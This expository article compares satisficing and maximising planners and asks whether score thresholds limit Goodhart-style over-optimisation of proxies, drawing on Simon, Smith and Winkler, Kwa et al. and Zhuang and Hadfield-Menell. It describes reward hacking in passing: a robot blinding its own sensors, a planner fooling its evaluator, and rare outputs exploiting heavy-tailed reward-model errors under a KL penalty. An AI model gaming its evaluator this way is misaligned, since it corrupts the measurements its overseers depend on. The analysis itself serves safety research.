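# Satisficing and optimising planners: do threshold targets reduce the over-optimisation of proxies?

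## Planners, proxy scores and thresholds

A planner is a system that chooses a course of action by generating candidate plans, scoring them and selecting one. Examples include route-finding software, chess programs and AI agents working out their next steps. The score usually only approximates what the planner's designers want, because that is hard to specify or check. An optimising planner takes the highest-scoring plan it can find, while a satisficing planner takes one that scores well enough. When the score is imperfect, searching for a very high score can lead to a plan that turns out badly. Satisficing interests people who work on AI safety because it seems an easy way to reduce this risk, though how well it works depends on the details of the planner.

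### The parts of a planner

Suppose a depot sends one van to twelve customers. A plan is the order in which the van visits them. The *generator* proposes plans, for example by shuffling the list at random or altering a plan that has already scored well. The *evaluator* calculates the average arrival time for each plan and gives earlier averages higher scores. A *stopping rule* determines when the generator stops, and a *selection rule* determines which scored plan goes to the driver.

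The depot's manager wants every customer served during opening hours, the frozen goods still frozen and the driver fit to work tomorrow. That is her true objective, and average arrival time is a proxy for it. The two usually agree, since a route that zigzags across town has a poor average and is also bad for the customers and the driver. They conflict over a clinic far out on the ring road. Going there early delays the other eleven customers, so the routes with the best averages leave the clinic until last, and the van arrives after it has closed. This happens even though the evaluator correctly computed what the manager told it to compute.

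Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treat this gap as a source of accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produces harmful results. Their simplest case is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the penalty doesn't cover electrical sockets, walls or anything else the designer didn't think to list. They also imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its environment is free of messes, and which might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. Both plans score well, the first because the score omits something that matters and the second because the robot corrupts the measurement.

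A *maximiser* selects the plan with the highest score it can find. Twelve stops allow 479,001,600 different orders, and a program that tries 500 of them and uses the best is still a maximiser, even though its search is limited. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose score reaches a set threshold, such as an average arrival before 11.30, and stops searching because that plan is good enough. Philosophers draw a similar distinction. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On Settling*, a review of Robert Goodin's book of that name, counts a cap on search time as a form of maximising under constraint, and contrasts it with settling for a particular level of payoff. Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing* reports that David Schmidtz likewise thinks someone who stops early to save time may still be optimising.

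### Where satisficing comes from

Herbert Simon coined the term "satisficing". In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he traced the idea to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree about the programme's aims, but they argued continually over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. The economics he had studied suggested that they should balance the marginal return on one against the marginal return on the other, but they couldn't, because nobody had a measurable function relating spending to good recreation. Each man instead judged by a more immediate goal. One saw the playground as a green space to keep up, and the other saw it as a place where children could play with adult guidance.

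Cases like this gave Simon the theme of his book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). The classical model requires a decision maker to know all the alternatives, work out the consequences of each and compare them on a single consistent scale. Real decision makers can rarely do any of this. Simon's papers of 1955 and 1956 described how they could instead form an aspiration about how good an alternative they should find, search, and take the first one that meets it. "I called this mode of selection satisficing," Simon told his audience.

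Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search a planner must do. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. When he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

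Simon's lecture includes both thresholds and proxies among the devices that make hard decisions tractable. People can replace optimal choices with satisfactory ones, and abstract goals with tangible subgoals, because they can observe and measure whether a subgoal has been reached. But Simon argues for thresholds because searching takes resources and computation is limited, not because the measure may be faulty. Slote, whose Tanner lecture *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* defends the view that a rational person need not do the best he can for himself, does not seem to be motivated by faulty measures either. Proxies add a separate reason for restraint, because the plan with the higher score may be the worse plan.

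### A threshold in the search and a threshold in the goal

Simon's 1955 paper contains two different thresholds, and much later confusion is easier to follow once they are apart.

One kind of threshold is part of the goal itself. Simon lets the pay-off take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then both have a pay-off of 1, so the extra $9,000 adds nothing to it.

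The other is in the search, where the decision maker considers alternatives one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. A seller of this sort may well prefer $25,000 to $16,000, and would take the larger offer if he had both at once. He accepts $16,000 because it is the first satisfactory offer he receives.

Simon expected readers to object to the two-valued pay-off, since a rational seller surely prefers the higher price. One of his replies was that the seller may receive offers in sequence and have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. So from the start, the case for a threshold in the goal rested partly on a fact about the search.

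A better reason for the confusion is that the thresholds recommend the same behaviour when a plan's results are certain. Suppose any result above the line counts as 1, and the planner has found a plan whose every possible outcome lies above the line. Simon points out that no further information could then improve the choice. A maximiser of the two-valued pay-off would also stop at the first acceptable plan, if it had any reason to save effort.

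Putting the threshold in the stopping rule and putting it in the goal lead to different behaviour when outcomes are uncertain. If the threshold is in the stopping rule, the depot's planner stops at the first route whose predicted average is earlier than 11.30. If it is in the goal, a route scores 1 only if the van's actual average on the day is earlier than 11.30, and some routes are more likely to achieve that than others. A planner that maximises its chance of scoring 1 therefore has a reason to keep searching long after it has found a route that will probably meet the threshold.

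Definitions of satisficing do not always make clear whether the threshold is in the goal or in the search. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the theory of AI alignment first appears, a satisficer "aims to reach a set level of utility rather than maximizing utility", which sounds like a threshold in the goal. Simon's account of ending a search sounds like a threshold in the search. Tucker (2017) makes a related distinction between two people. Suzy is a satisficer, who gets what she really wants once she has enough. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but sometimes takes less because the better option would conflict with something else she cares about, such as respecting someone's rights. The two may make the same choice, but Mary would take the maximum if nothing held her back. A planner with a threshold only in its search resembles Mary, since its evaluator still ranks plans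 it never reached above the one it took.

### Optimisation pressure in bits

Raw scores are a poor guide to how much less a satisficer requires than a maximiser. Moving the average arrival from 11.40 to 11.20, for example, might be trivial or nearly impossible, depending on the town. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring how rare a result is instead.

The calculation needs a *base distribution*, meaning the probabilities with which plans would turn up before any selection by score. For the depot, let every order of the twelve stops be equally likely. Let *p* be the chance that a single random draw scores at least as well as the plan in question. The optimisation pressure behind that plan, in bits, is

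log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*).

If one random order in 1,024 would do at least as well as the chosen route, the route represents 10 bits of optimisation, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Each further bit halves the share of plans that would do as well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second-best of eight outcomes represents 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

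If there are no ties, the depot's single best order carries about 28.8 bits. A threshold at 10 bits leaves 467,775 acceptable orders, which may well include some that get the van to the clinic before it closes. They also include the best-scoring order, because the threshold sets a minimum of 10 bits but no maximum. A satisficer whose generator happens to propose the 28.8-bit route first will therefore send the van out on it.

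One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure ignores the number of trials. That is right, because bits describe how rare a result is, not how much work it took to get. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the base distribution is more or less the entire problem. Getting a taco is much easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so the amount of optimisation it represents depends heavily on where one starts.

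The number of bits also depends on the generator. *Searching for Search* (2022) observes that a search can work in a compressed representation of its problem, where satisfactory solutions make up a larger fraction of a smaller space. A route that scores 10 bits against random shuffling might score only 2 against the habits of an experienced dispatcher. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) also presents evidence against the prospect of a general theory of optimisation modelled on Claude Shannon's theory of information. Bits are still useful for comparing two planners against the same base distribution, but a figure in bits means very little unless the base distribution is stated.

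### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), a paper on tuning AI agents, describes how the measured reward rises as optimisation pressure increases, while true performance eventually falls. Selecting on a decent proxy helps at first. Over-optimisation begins past the turning point, when the score is still rising but true performance has started to drop.

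*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case small enough to check by hand. A text generator has three possible outputs, and the proxy mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature that is strong in the third output.

| Output | Chance in the base distribution | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
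| Third | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Drawing an output at random gives an average acceptability of 0.743. A maximiser picks the third output, which is the rarest and the worst, and gets an acceptability of 0.4. That choice takes about 5.6 bits of selection.

With a threshold of 0.6, the first and third outputs are both acceptable. A satisficer that draws from the base distribution until it finds an acceptable output will end with the first one about 96% of the time, for an average of 0.88. That beats both the maximiser and random choice, and roughly half of all draws meet the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.63 removes the benefit, because only the third output then qualifies. The benefit also disappears at 0.6 if the generator proposes the third output first. If the threshold is part of the goal, the first and third outputs tie, so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule.

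The last column makes the numbers easy to choose, but a real designer does not have it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation pressure. The conclusion seems fair, but not knowing the breaking point also makes it hard to say where the limit should go.

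*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a partial and more hopeful result. If an agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, some proxy exists that improves on the present level of performance, however little information the designer conveys about the true objective. This condition limits what the agent is able to do, whereas a threshold limits only the score it must reach, and even a highly capable planner can have a modest threshold. It is still an open question when aiming below the maximum leads to better results for such a planner.

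## Why the highest-scoring plan exploits errors in the score

Aiming below the maximum score helps only if pushing the score higher would make the plan worse. Whether it would depends on the kind of error in the score. Ordinary random errors are fairly harmless, because a higher score still means a better plan on average. Rare but enormous errors can make the highest-scoring plans worse, and so can leaving out of the score something that those plans use up.

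### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the depot's planner has to estimate how long each street takes to drive. Some estimates are too long and others too short, but they are right on average. The top-ranked route usually wins partly because it is quick and partly because the planner underestimated the times for its streets. The van will therefore tend to arrive later than predicted, even though no estimate was biased when the planner made it.

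Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) described this effect for decision analysts, who rank alternatives by estimates such as expected net present value. Each estimate is an alternative's true value plus an error. The errors average zero across all the alternatives, but a positive error makes an alternative more likely to be chosen, so the estimate for the chosen alternative is too high on average. The average amount by which it exceeds the true value is the expected disappointment.

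Smith and Winkler's simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, since an alternative that is far better than the rest will be chosen whatever its error. This pattern remained after *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results.

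Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards the typical value of similar alternatives. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a separate article, published a year after theirs, that also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

The adjustment doesn't always change the decision. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If every estimate is equally noisy, the adjustment shrinks them all by the same factor, so the same alternative ranks first, with a lower expected value. If some estimates are noisier than others, the top choice can change. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 3/(1 + 4), or 0.6, while an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks only to 1. A planner that ranks by raw estimates would choose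 the first plan, which is worse on average. This matters for planners because an evaluator probably makes its largest errors on unusual plans, which will then be too common at the top of the ranking.

### The best of a hundred and the best of a million

The optimizer's curse doesn't imply that a planner should avoid searching too hard for a high score. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

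If a planner draws 100 plans and picks the one with the highest score, that score will average about 3.5. True value and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of this on average, or about 1.8.

If the planner draws a million plans instead, the best scores about 6.9, and half of that is again error. The gap between the best plan's score and its true value has nearly doubled, from 1.8 to 3.4, but the true value has nearly doubled too, so the planner still gets a better plan.

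With a threshold of 2, the planner draws plans at random until one scores at least 2. This takes about thirteen draws, and the accepted plan has an average true value of 1.3. Stopping there is sensible if draws take a lot of time or compute, but it doesn't protect against a faulty score, since the planner would have done better by continuing to draw.

This conclusion also holds for a noisier evaluator. If the error has standard deviation σ, a plan with score *s* has an average true value of *s*/(1 + σ<sup>2</sup>). When σ is 3, the average true value is only a tenth of the score, but a plan that scores 10 is still better on average than one that scores 5. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), sort Goodhart effects into four kinds and call this one regressional, after regression to the mean.

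### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on the shape of the error distribution. Normal errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every positive *t*,

e<sup>*tx*</sup> · P(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞.

A very large total from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as wealth, usually comes from one extreme value. If two strangers have a combined fortune of four billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other an ordinary person. Height is not heavy-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall.

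In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write a plan's score as *U* = *X* + *V*, where *V* is true value and *X* is error, and consider the average *V* among plans that score at least *t*. They note that this could describe a satisficing agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions. Suppose *X* and *V* are independent, *X* satisfies a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness, and *V* has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. Then as *t* rises, the average true value of the acceptable plans approaches the average for all plans. They call this catastrophic Goodhart because extremely strong selection ends up no better than no selection. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the acceptable plans rises without limit as *t* rises.

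A numerical example shows the point at which higher scores start to predict lower true value. True value is still standard normal, but the error follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

| Score of the plan | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
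| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

Up to a score of about 3, plans with higher scores tend to have higher true values in both columns. Most plans that score 3 combine a decent true value with a moderate error. Almost no plan scores 20 that way, because a true value near 20 is practically impossible, while an error of 20 is only rare. An error of 20 is also not much rarer than an error of 19, so a plan with a true value of 1 is not much more likely to score 20 than a plan with a true value of 0.

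A threshold helps here. A satisficer that draws plans at random until one scores at least 2 needs about nine draws and gets an average true value of about 0.9. Raising the threshold to 6 lowers that average to about 0.5. A maximiser that takes the best of a million draws usually gets a score above 100, but its average true value is about 0.03. A satisficer with a demanding threshold therefore has a milder form of the maximiser's problem.

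The error in this example is still independent of true value, so it is regressional in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. Knowing that an error is regressional is therefore not enough to decide whether a planner should hold back.

### Rare plans with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues mainly study another way of limiting optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a *reward model* on people's judgements and then trains a language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. To stop the language model drifting too far from the original, or base, model, the developer usually subtracts a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the base model. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to an output, the KL divergence is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all outputs. It is small when the trained model rarely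 does anything that the base model would hardly ever do.

When scores are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. A model can change its base distribution just enough that the score exceeds a very high value *t* with probability *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. The average score then rises by about *c* or more, however large *t* is. But the KL divergence falls towards zero as *t* grows, because the model departs from its base behaviour less and less often.

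With the Student's *t* errors above and *c* equal to 5, one output in 200 would score over 1,000, at a KL divergence of about 0.07 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If instead five outputs in a million score over a million, the average still rises by at least 5, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. True value hardly changes because nearly every output comes from the base distribution, and the extra score comes from a few outputs with extremely large errors.

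The same construction defeats a threshold on the *average* score. Suppose a planner must reach an average of 5 while staying as close as possible to its base distribution. It stays closest by behaving normally almost always and, very occasionally, doing something with an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues make a similar argument about a reward that levels off as the average score rises. Once little reward is left to gain, the planner does best by reducing its divergence from the base distribution, and near-optimal policies end up with almost no gain in true value. A threshold that each plan must reach doesn't reward this strategy, because one enormous score can't make up for many ordinary ones.

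The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training, in which case true value might grow too.

### Errors in real reward models

Whether this applies to real evaluators depends on their errors, which nobody can observe directly without knowing the true value. Kwa and colleagues instead examined the distribution of scores, since a light-tailed score is strong evidence of a light-tailed error. They tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process) with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

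The scores looked light-tailed. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text were approximately normal. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were also light-tailed, but random text is a poor stand-in for what a trained model writes.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, which is very different from the low-divergence gamble in the theorem. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible sequences, and two small models are weak evidence about the evaluators developers now use.

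The good result for light-tailed errors also requires the error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate that. They give an example in which the score is unbiased at every level of true value and the errors are normally distributed. Plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the evaluator scores all other plans without error. A very high score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre plan with a large error, because excellent plans are rarer than large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value approaches 0 as the required score rises. It should approach 1, because plans at the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Their point still holds, because raising the required score never gets the average above 1.

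Researchers have observed true performance falling as a model optimises against a reward model, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest this happens because error and true performance are not independent, since whatever produces a large error may also be bad in its own right.

A learned evaluator can easily acquire errors of this kind. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes an image model that learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them, and so can fail on an insect against an unusual background. A planner searching for the image with the highest insect score might well end up with a picture of leaves. Because the errors come from a mistaken association, a search for high scores will select the images where that association is most misleading.

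One defence is to limit the score. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result, but point out that it can be the wrong reward. For example, a stock-trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed. If its designer clips the reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to seek gains beyond that range or, more worryingly, to avoid losses beyond it.

### Omissions that compete for the same resources

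So far the score has contained random error. A score can also mislead a planner because of what it omits, even if it is perfectly accurate about what it covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and people want more of each. A robot changes the world to increase a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The attributes draw on shared resources, so they can't all be high at once, and each has a minimum value.

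Their example is a system that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers use the sum of those two as the proxy.

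Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and none can fall below 0. True value, the sum of all four, starts at 17.6. As the system moves attention towards revenue and engagement, true value rises until it reaches 20, with each attribute at 5 and the proxy at 10. Beyond that, each gain in the proxy is smaller than the resulting loss in diversity and well-being, so true value falls. It is 18.6 when the proxy reaches 13, and 14.1 when the proxy reaches its maximum of about 14.1 and diversity and well-being are both at 0.

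Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the last step holds in general. If the world settles into a final state under optimisation of the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the state couldn't have been final.

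Whether this is a disaster depends on how bad the minimum is. Their main theorem therefore adds two conditions. The first is compactness. For any level of true value, the states that resources allow and that have at least that much value must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. The second condition is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. When both hold, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the compactness condition, given some technical assumptions. Returns diminish when each additional unit of something adds less value for the resources it takes.

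Manheim and Garrabrant use "extremal Goodhart" for a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions but fails in extreme ones, and that seems the best label here. Their causal kind covers cases where someone changes a measure without changing what it indicated, as when the cleaning robot switches off its own vision. Their last kind is adversarial, and its closest match in this subject is a planner that searches for ways to fool its evaluator.

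A threshold could clearly help the recommendation system, which should ideally stop at a proxy score of 10. But this assumes that the system moves attention without wasting any. Revenue and engagement at 5 each, with diversity and well-being at 0, also give a proxy score of 10, but true value is then only 10, which is worse than the maximiser's 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell face the same problem when they let a person switch the robot off. In the worst case, the robot destroys a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. To get a better result, they assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this is needed to raise the proxy. Under that assumption, raising a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most also raises true value, as long as the changes are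 small enough.

### An objection to the compactness condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of this model, Neth accepts that omitted attributes end up at their minimum but argues that compactness doesn't explain why this is bad. He thinks the condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

His example has two attributes, happiness and beauty, and true value is their sum. Resources limit them so that 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> is at most 20, and neither can fall below 0. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness and maximises it will end with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. True value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether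 true value falls. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall low enough, which the lower limit of 0 prevents here.

The compactness condition is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes the sum of happiness and beauty through a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and maximising happiness still leads to the same lopsided world. But true value now has a lower limit, so the condition fails and the theorem no longer applies.

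Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't reach a best possible state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications could satisfy Actual Balance, because publishing only trivial papers, however many, would be worse than its present record.

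This account seems better because it compares the present state with the state a maximiser would reach, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to use one. It also explains why the same proxy can be worth maximising in a bad situation and dangerous to maximise in a good one. In Neth's example, someone would choose the maximiser over doing nothing if they started with 2 of each, but not if they started with 3 of each.

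Neth's results only concern where optimisation ends up, not how soon true value starts to fall. He also discusses stopping once true value begins to fall. This avoids the need to measure true value exactly, but somebody still has to know whether it is rising or falling. This can be hard to tell, because a plan's effects may be slow to appear and a decline may have an unrelated cause.

### How much information a safe score needs

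In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that avoiding omissions by putting everything important into the score could take an impractical amount of information. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

The paper compares two agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes and will mostly be useless. For example, a humanoid robot with a random control program falls over and lies there. The second knows its environment thoroughly but maximises a random score. It can do far more damage because it is competent enough to rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. The paper counts a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety level set somewhere between the outcomes of these two agents.

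Their theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true objective if a maximiser is to stay above the safety level:

information ≥ (1/*a*) × KL(*v* ‖ *u*)

Here *v* is the safety level, and *u* is roughly how well the agent does with the best score that contains no information about the designer's wishes, plus an allowance for variation. The KL term measures the difference between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *u*, and it grows as *u* approaches zero. *a* is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring about the most attainable outcome would succeed, averaged over possible environments. Dividing by *a* accounts for the fact that a good outcome may turn out to be impossible, in which case the agent needs to know of another. If each good outcome is attainable one time in a million, the agent needs to know of about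 a million.

With *v* at 0.5, *u* at 0.01 and *a* at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical photograph takes up. If *a* is one in a billion, it is about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about what people want, but not an unattainable amount. The paper's own estimate for a coding agent is far larger, at millions or billions of terabytes, because it assumes that specifying a single outcome, including all the agent's future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. But specifying a safe outcome would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, it would take fewer than seven bits.

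The theorem also assumes that true rewards are independent and identically distributed across outcomes. Learning that one outcome is terrible then gives no information about another that differs from it by a single line in a log file. Real preferences are not independent in this way, and a learned score is useful largely because it generalises. The paper relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards between cells. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole cell is. The paper argues that this number can remain tiny, but it assumes that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems doubtful for the cells that matter. An agent that manages an electricity grid may be very likely to keep the lights on even if it has no chance of producing one exact sequence of logs.

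The theorem shows how a maximiser's need for information could become enormous, but not that it is enormous in practice. The theorem also assumes that the set of results the agent could bring about carries no information about which outcomes people value.

The paper's more useful result here is "Goldilocks' Law", which concerns limited agents. It replaces the full maximiser with an agent that trades off its proxy score against its KL divergence from a starting distribution. That distribution is uniform over the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the particular environment or objective. λ sets the weight on the score, so it measures optimisation pressure. If some of the starting policies might be better than others, there is a proxy and a value of λ that together do better than no optimisation. If that proxy also carries less information than the minimum in the earlier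 theorem, fully optimising it is catastrophic, so some limited amount of pressure is better than either none or full optimisation.

The law guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so it need not apply to the one a designer has. If a score ranks plans in exactly the wrong order, any amount of optimisation pressure makes things worse, and reducing the pressure only slows the damage. The law also doesn't provide a method for finding the right λ.

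### When a threshold can help

In all these cases, the effect of a threshold depends on how the average true value of plans changes as their proxy score rises. A threshold protects against a faulty score only if that average starts to fall beyond some score.

A maximiser gets the value of the curve at the highest score it can find, while a satisficer that draws acceptable plans at random gets an average of the curve over all scores above its threshold. If the curve rises throughout, as it does with normal errors, no such average can beat the value at the top, so the threshold can only save search effort. If the curve levels off without falling, the extra search is wasted but does no harm. With the heavy-tailed errors, the curve peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls towards zero, which is why a threshold of 2 does so well.

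For the maximiser to do much worse than the satisficer, true value has to peak and then fall as the score rises. The threshold also has to be low enough that most acceptable plans are near the peak or before it, and the maximiser has to be able to search well past the peak. With the same heavy-tailed errors, a maximiser that looked at only ten plans would seldom get far enough to do much worse than the satisficer.

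The curve also depends on how plans are generated, because it averages over the plans the generator would propose at each score. In the recommendation example, a generator that moves attention gradually from its starting point produces plans with an average true value of 20 at a proxy score of 10. A generator that proposes wasteful plans could average only 10 at the same score. With the same evaluator and threshold in both cases, the threshold is useful only with the first generator.

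## Why a planner might stop at a good-enough plan

Most planners that stop early do so because searching for a better plan takes time and computation, and the best plan may be out of reach anyway. These are good reasons to use a threshold, but they have nothing to do with faulty scores. They also determine how high the threshold is, and therefore whether it happens to protect against over-optimisation.

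### The cost of another look

Suppose for now that the evaluator is accurate, so a plan's score is its true value. The planner draws plans at random from a known distribution and loses a fixed amount of value *c* for each plan it generates and scores. After each draw, it can use that plan or draw another. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, call this the classical search problem. The aim is to maximise the value of the chosen plan minus *c* for each plan drawn.

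Let *z* be the value at which the planner is indifferent between stopping and looking once more. Another look helps only if it turns up a plan worth more than *z*, and the gain is then the difference between the two. If *F* is the distribution of values, the cost of a look equals the expected gain when

*c* = ∫<sub>*z*</sub><sup>∞</sup> (*x* − *z*) d*F*(*x*).

Drawing another plan is worthwhile until the planner has one worth more than *z*, after which another draw costs more than it is likely to gain. Every draw comes from the same distribution at the same cost, so *z* stays the same throughout the search, and the best rule is to accept the first plan worth at least *z*. McMillan and Rothschild point out that a searcher following this rule never has reason to return to an option it has rejected.

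For example, suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and each look reduces the planner's net value by 0.02. The chance that a new plan beats *z* is 1 − *z*, and the average gain when it does is (1 − *z*)/2, so the expected gain is (1 − *z*)<sup>2</sup>/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives *z* = 0.8. One plan in five is worth at least that much, so the search takes five looks on average.

| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average value of the accepted plan | Average value after search costs |
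|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

At the best threshold, the average value after search costs equals the threshold, because a planner should reject a plan only if starting again is worth more than keeping it. *13.5 Search*, a textbook section on shopping, gives a similar example in which the shopper wants a low price instead of a high value. If prices are uniform between 0 and 1 and each visit to a shop costs 0.02, the shopper should buy at the first price of 0.2 or less.

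Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) extended the rule to a searcher with several sources, each with its own *z*. The searcher tries the source with the highest *z* first and stops when the best find so far is worth more than the *z* of every untried source.

Weitzman's example is an organisation that can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, researching alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. But the organisation should research omega first, because it can stop there if omega succeeds and still try alpha if omega fails.

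Only values above *z* affect *z*, so a wider spread at the top raises it, however bad the other outcomes are. This is reasonable when the spread reflects real differences in value. But if an evaluator makes large, erratic errors on one source of plans, those errors also widen the spread of that source's scores. A planner that trusted the scores would set a high threshold for that source and try it early.

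### Is satisficing only disguised maximising?

The planner in the uniform example satisfices over plans, since it takes the first one worth at least 0.8. It also maximises, because no other threshold gives a higher average value after search costs. This suggests, in line with Schmidtz's view, that satisficing is just maximising with search costs included in the objective.

One reply is that the calculation requires knowing the distribution of values and how much effort it takes to examine an option, and Simon's decision makers usually know neither. Finding these out also takes effort, and deciding how much effort to put in is another search problem, so at some point the planner has to use a threshold it hasn't optimised.

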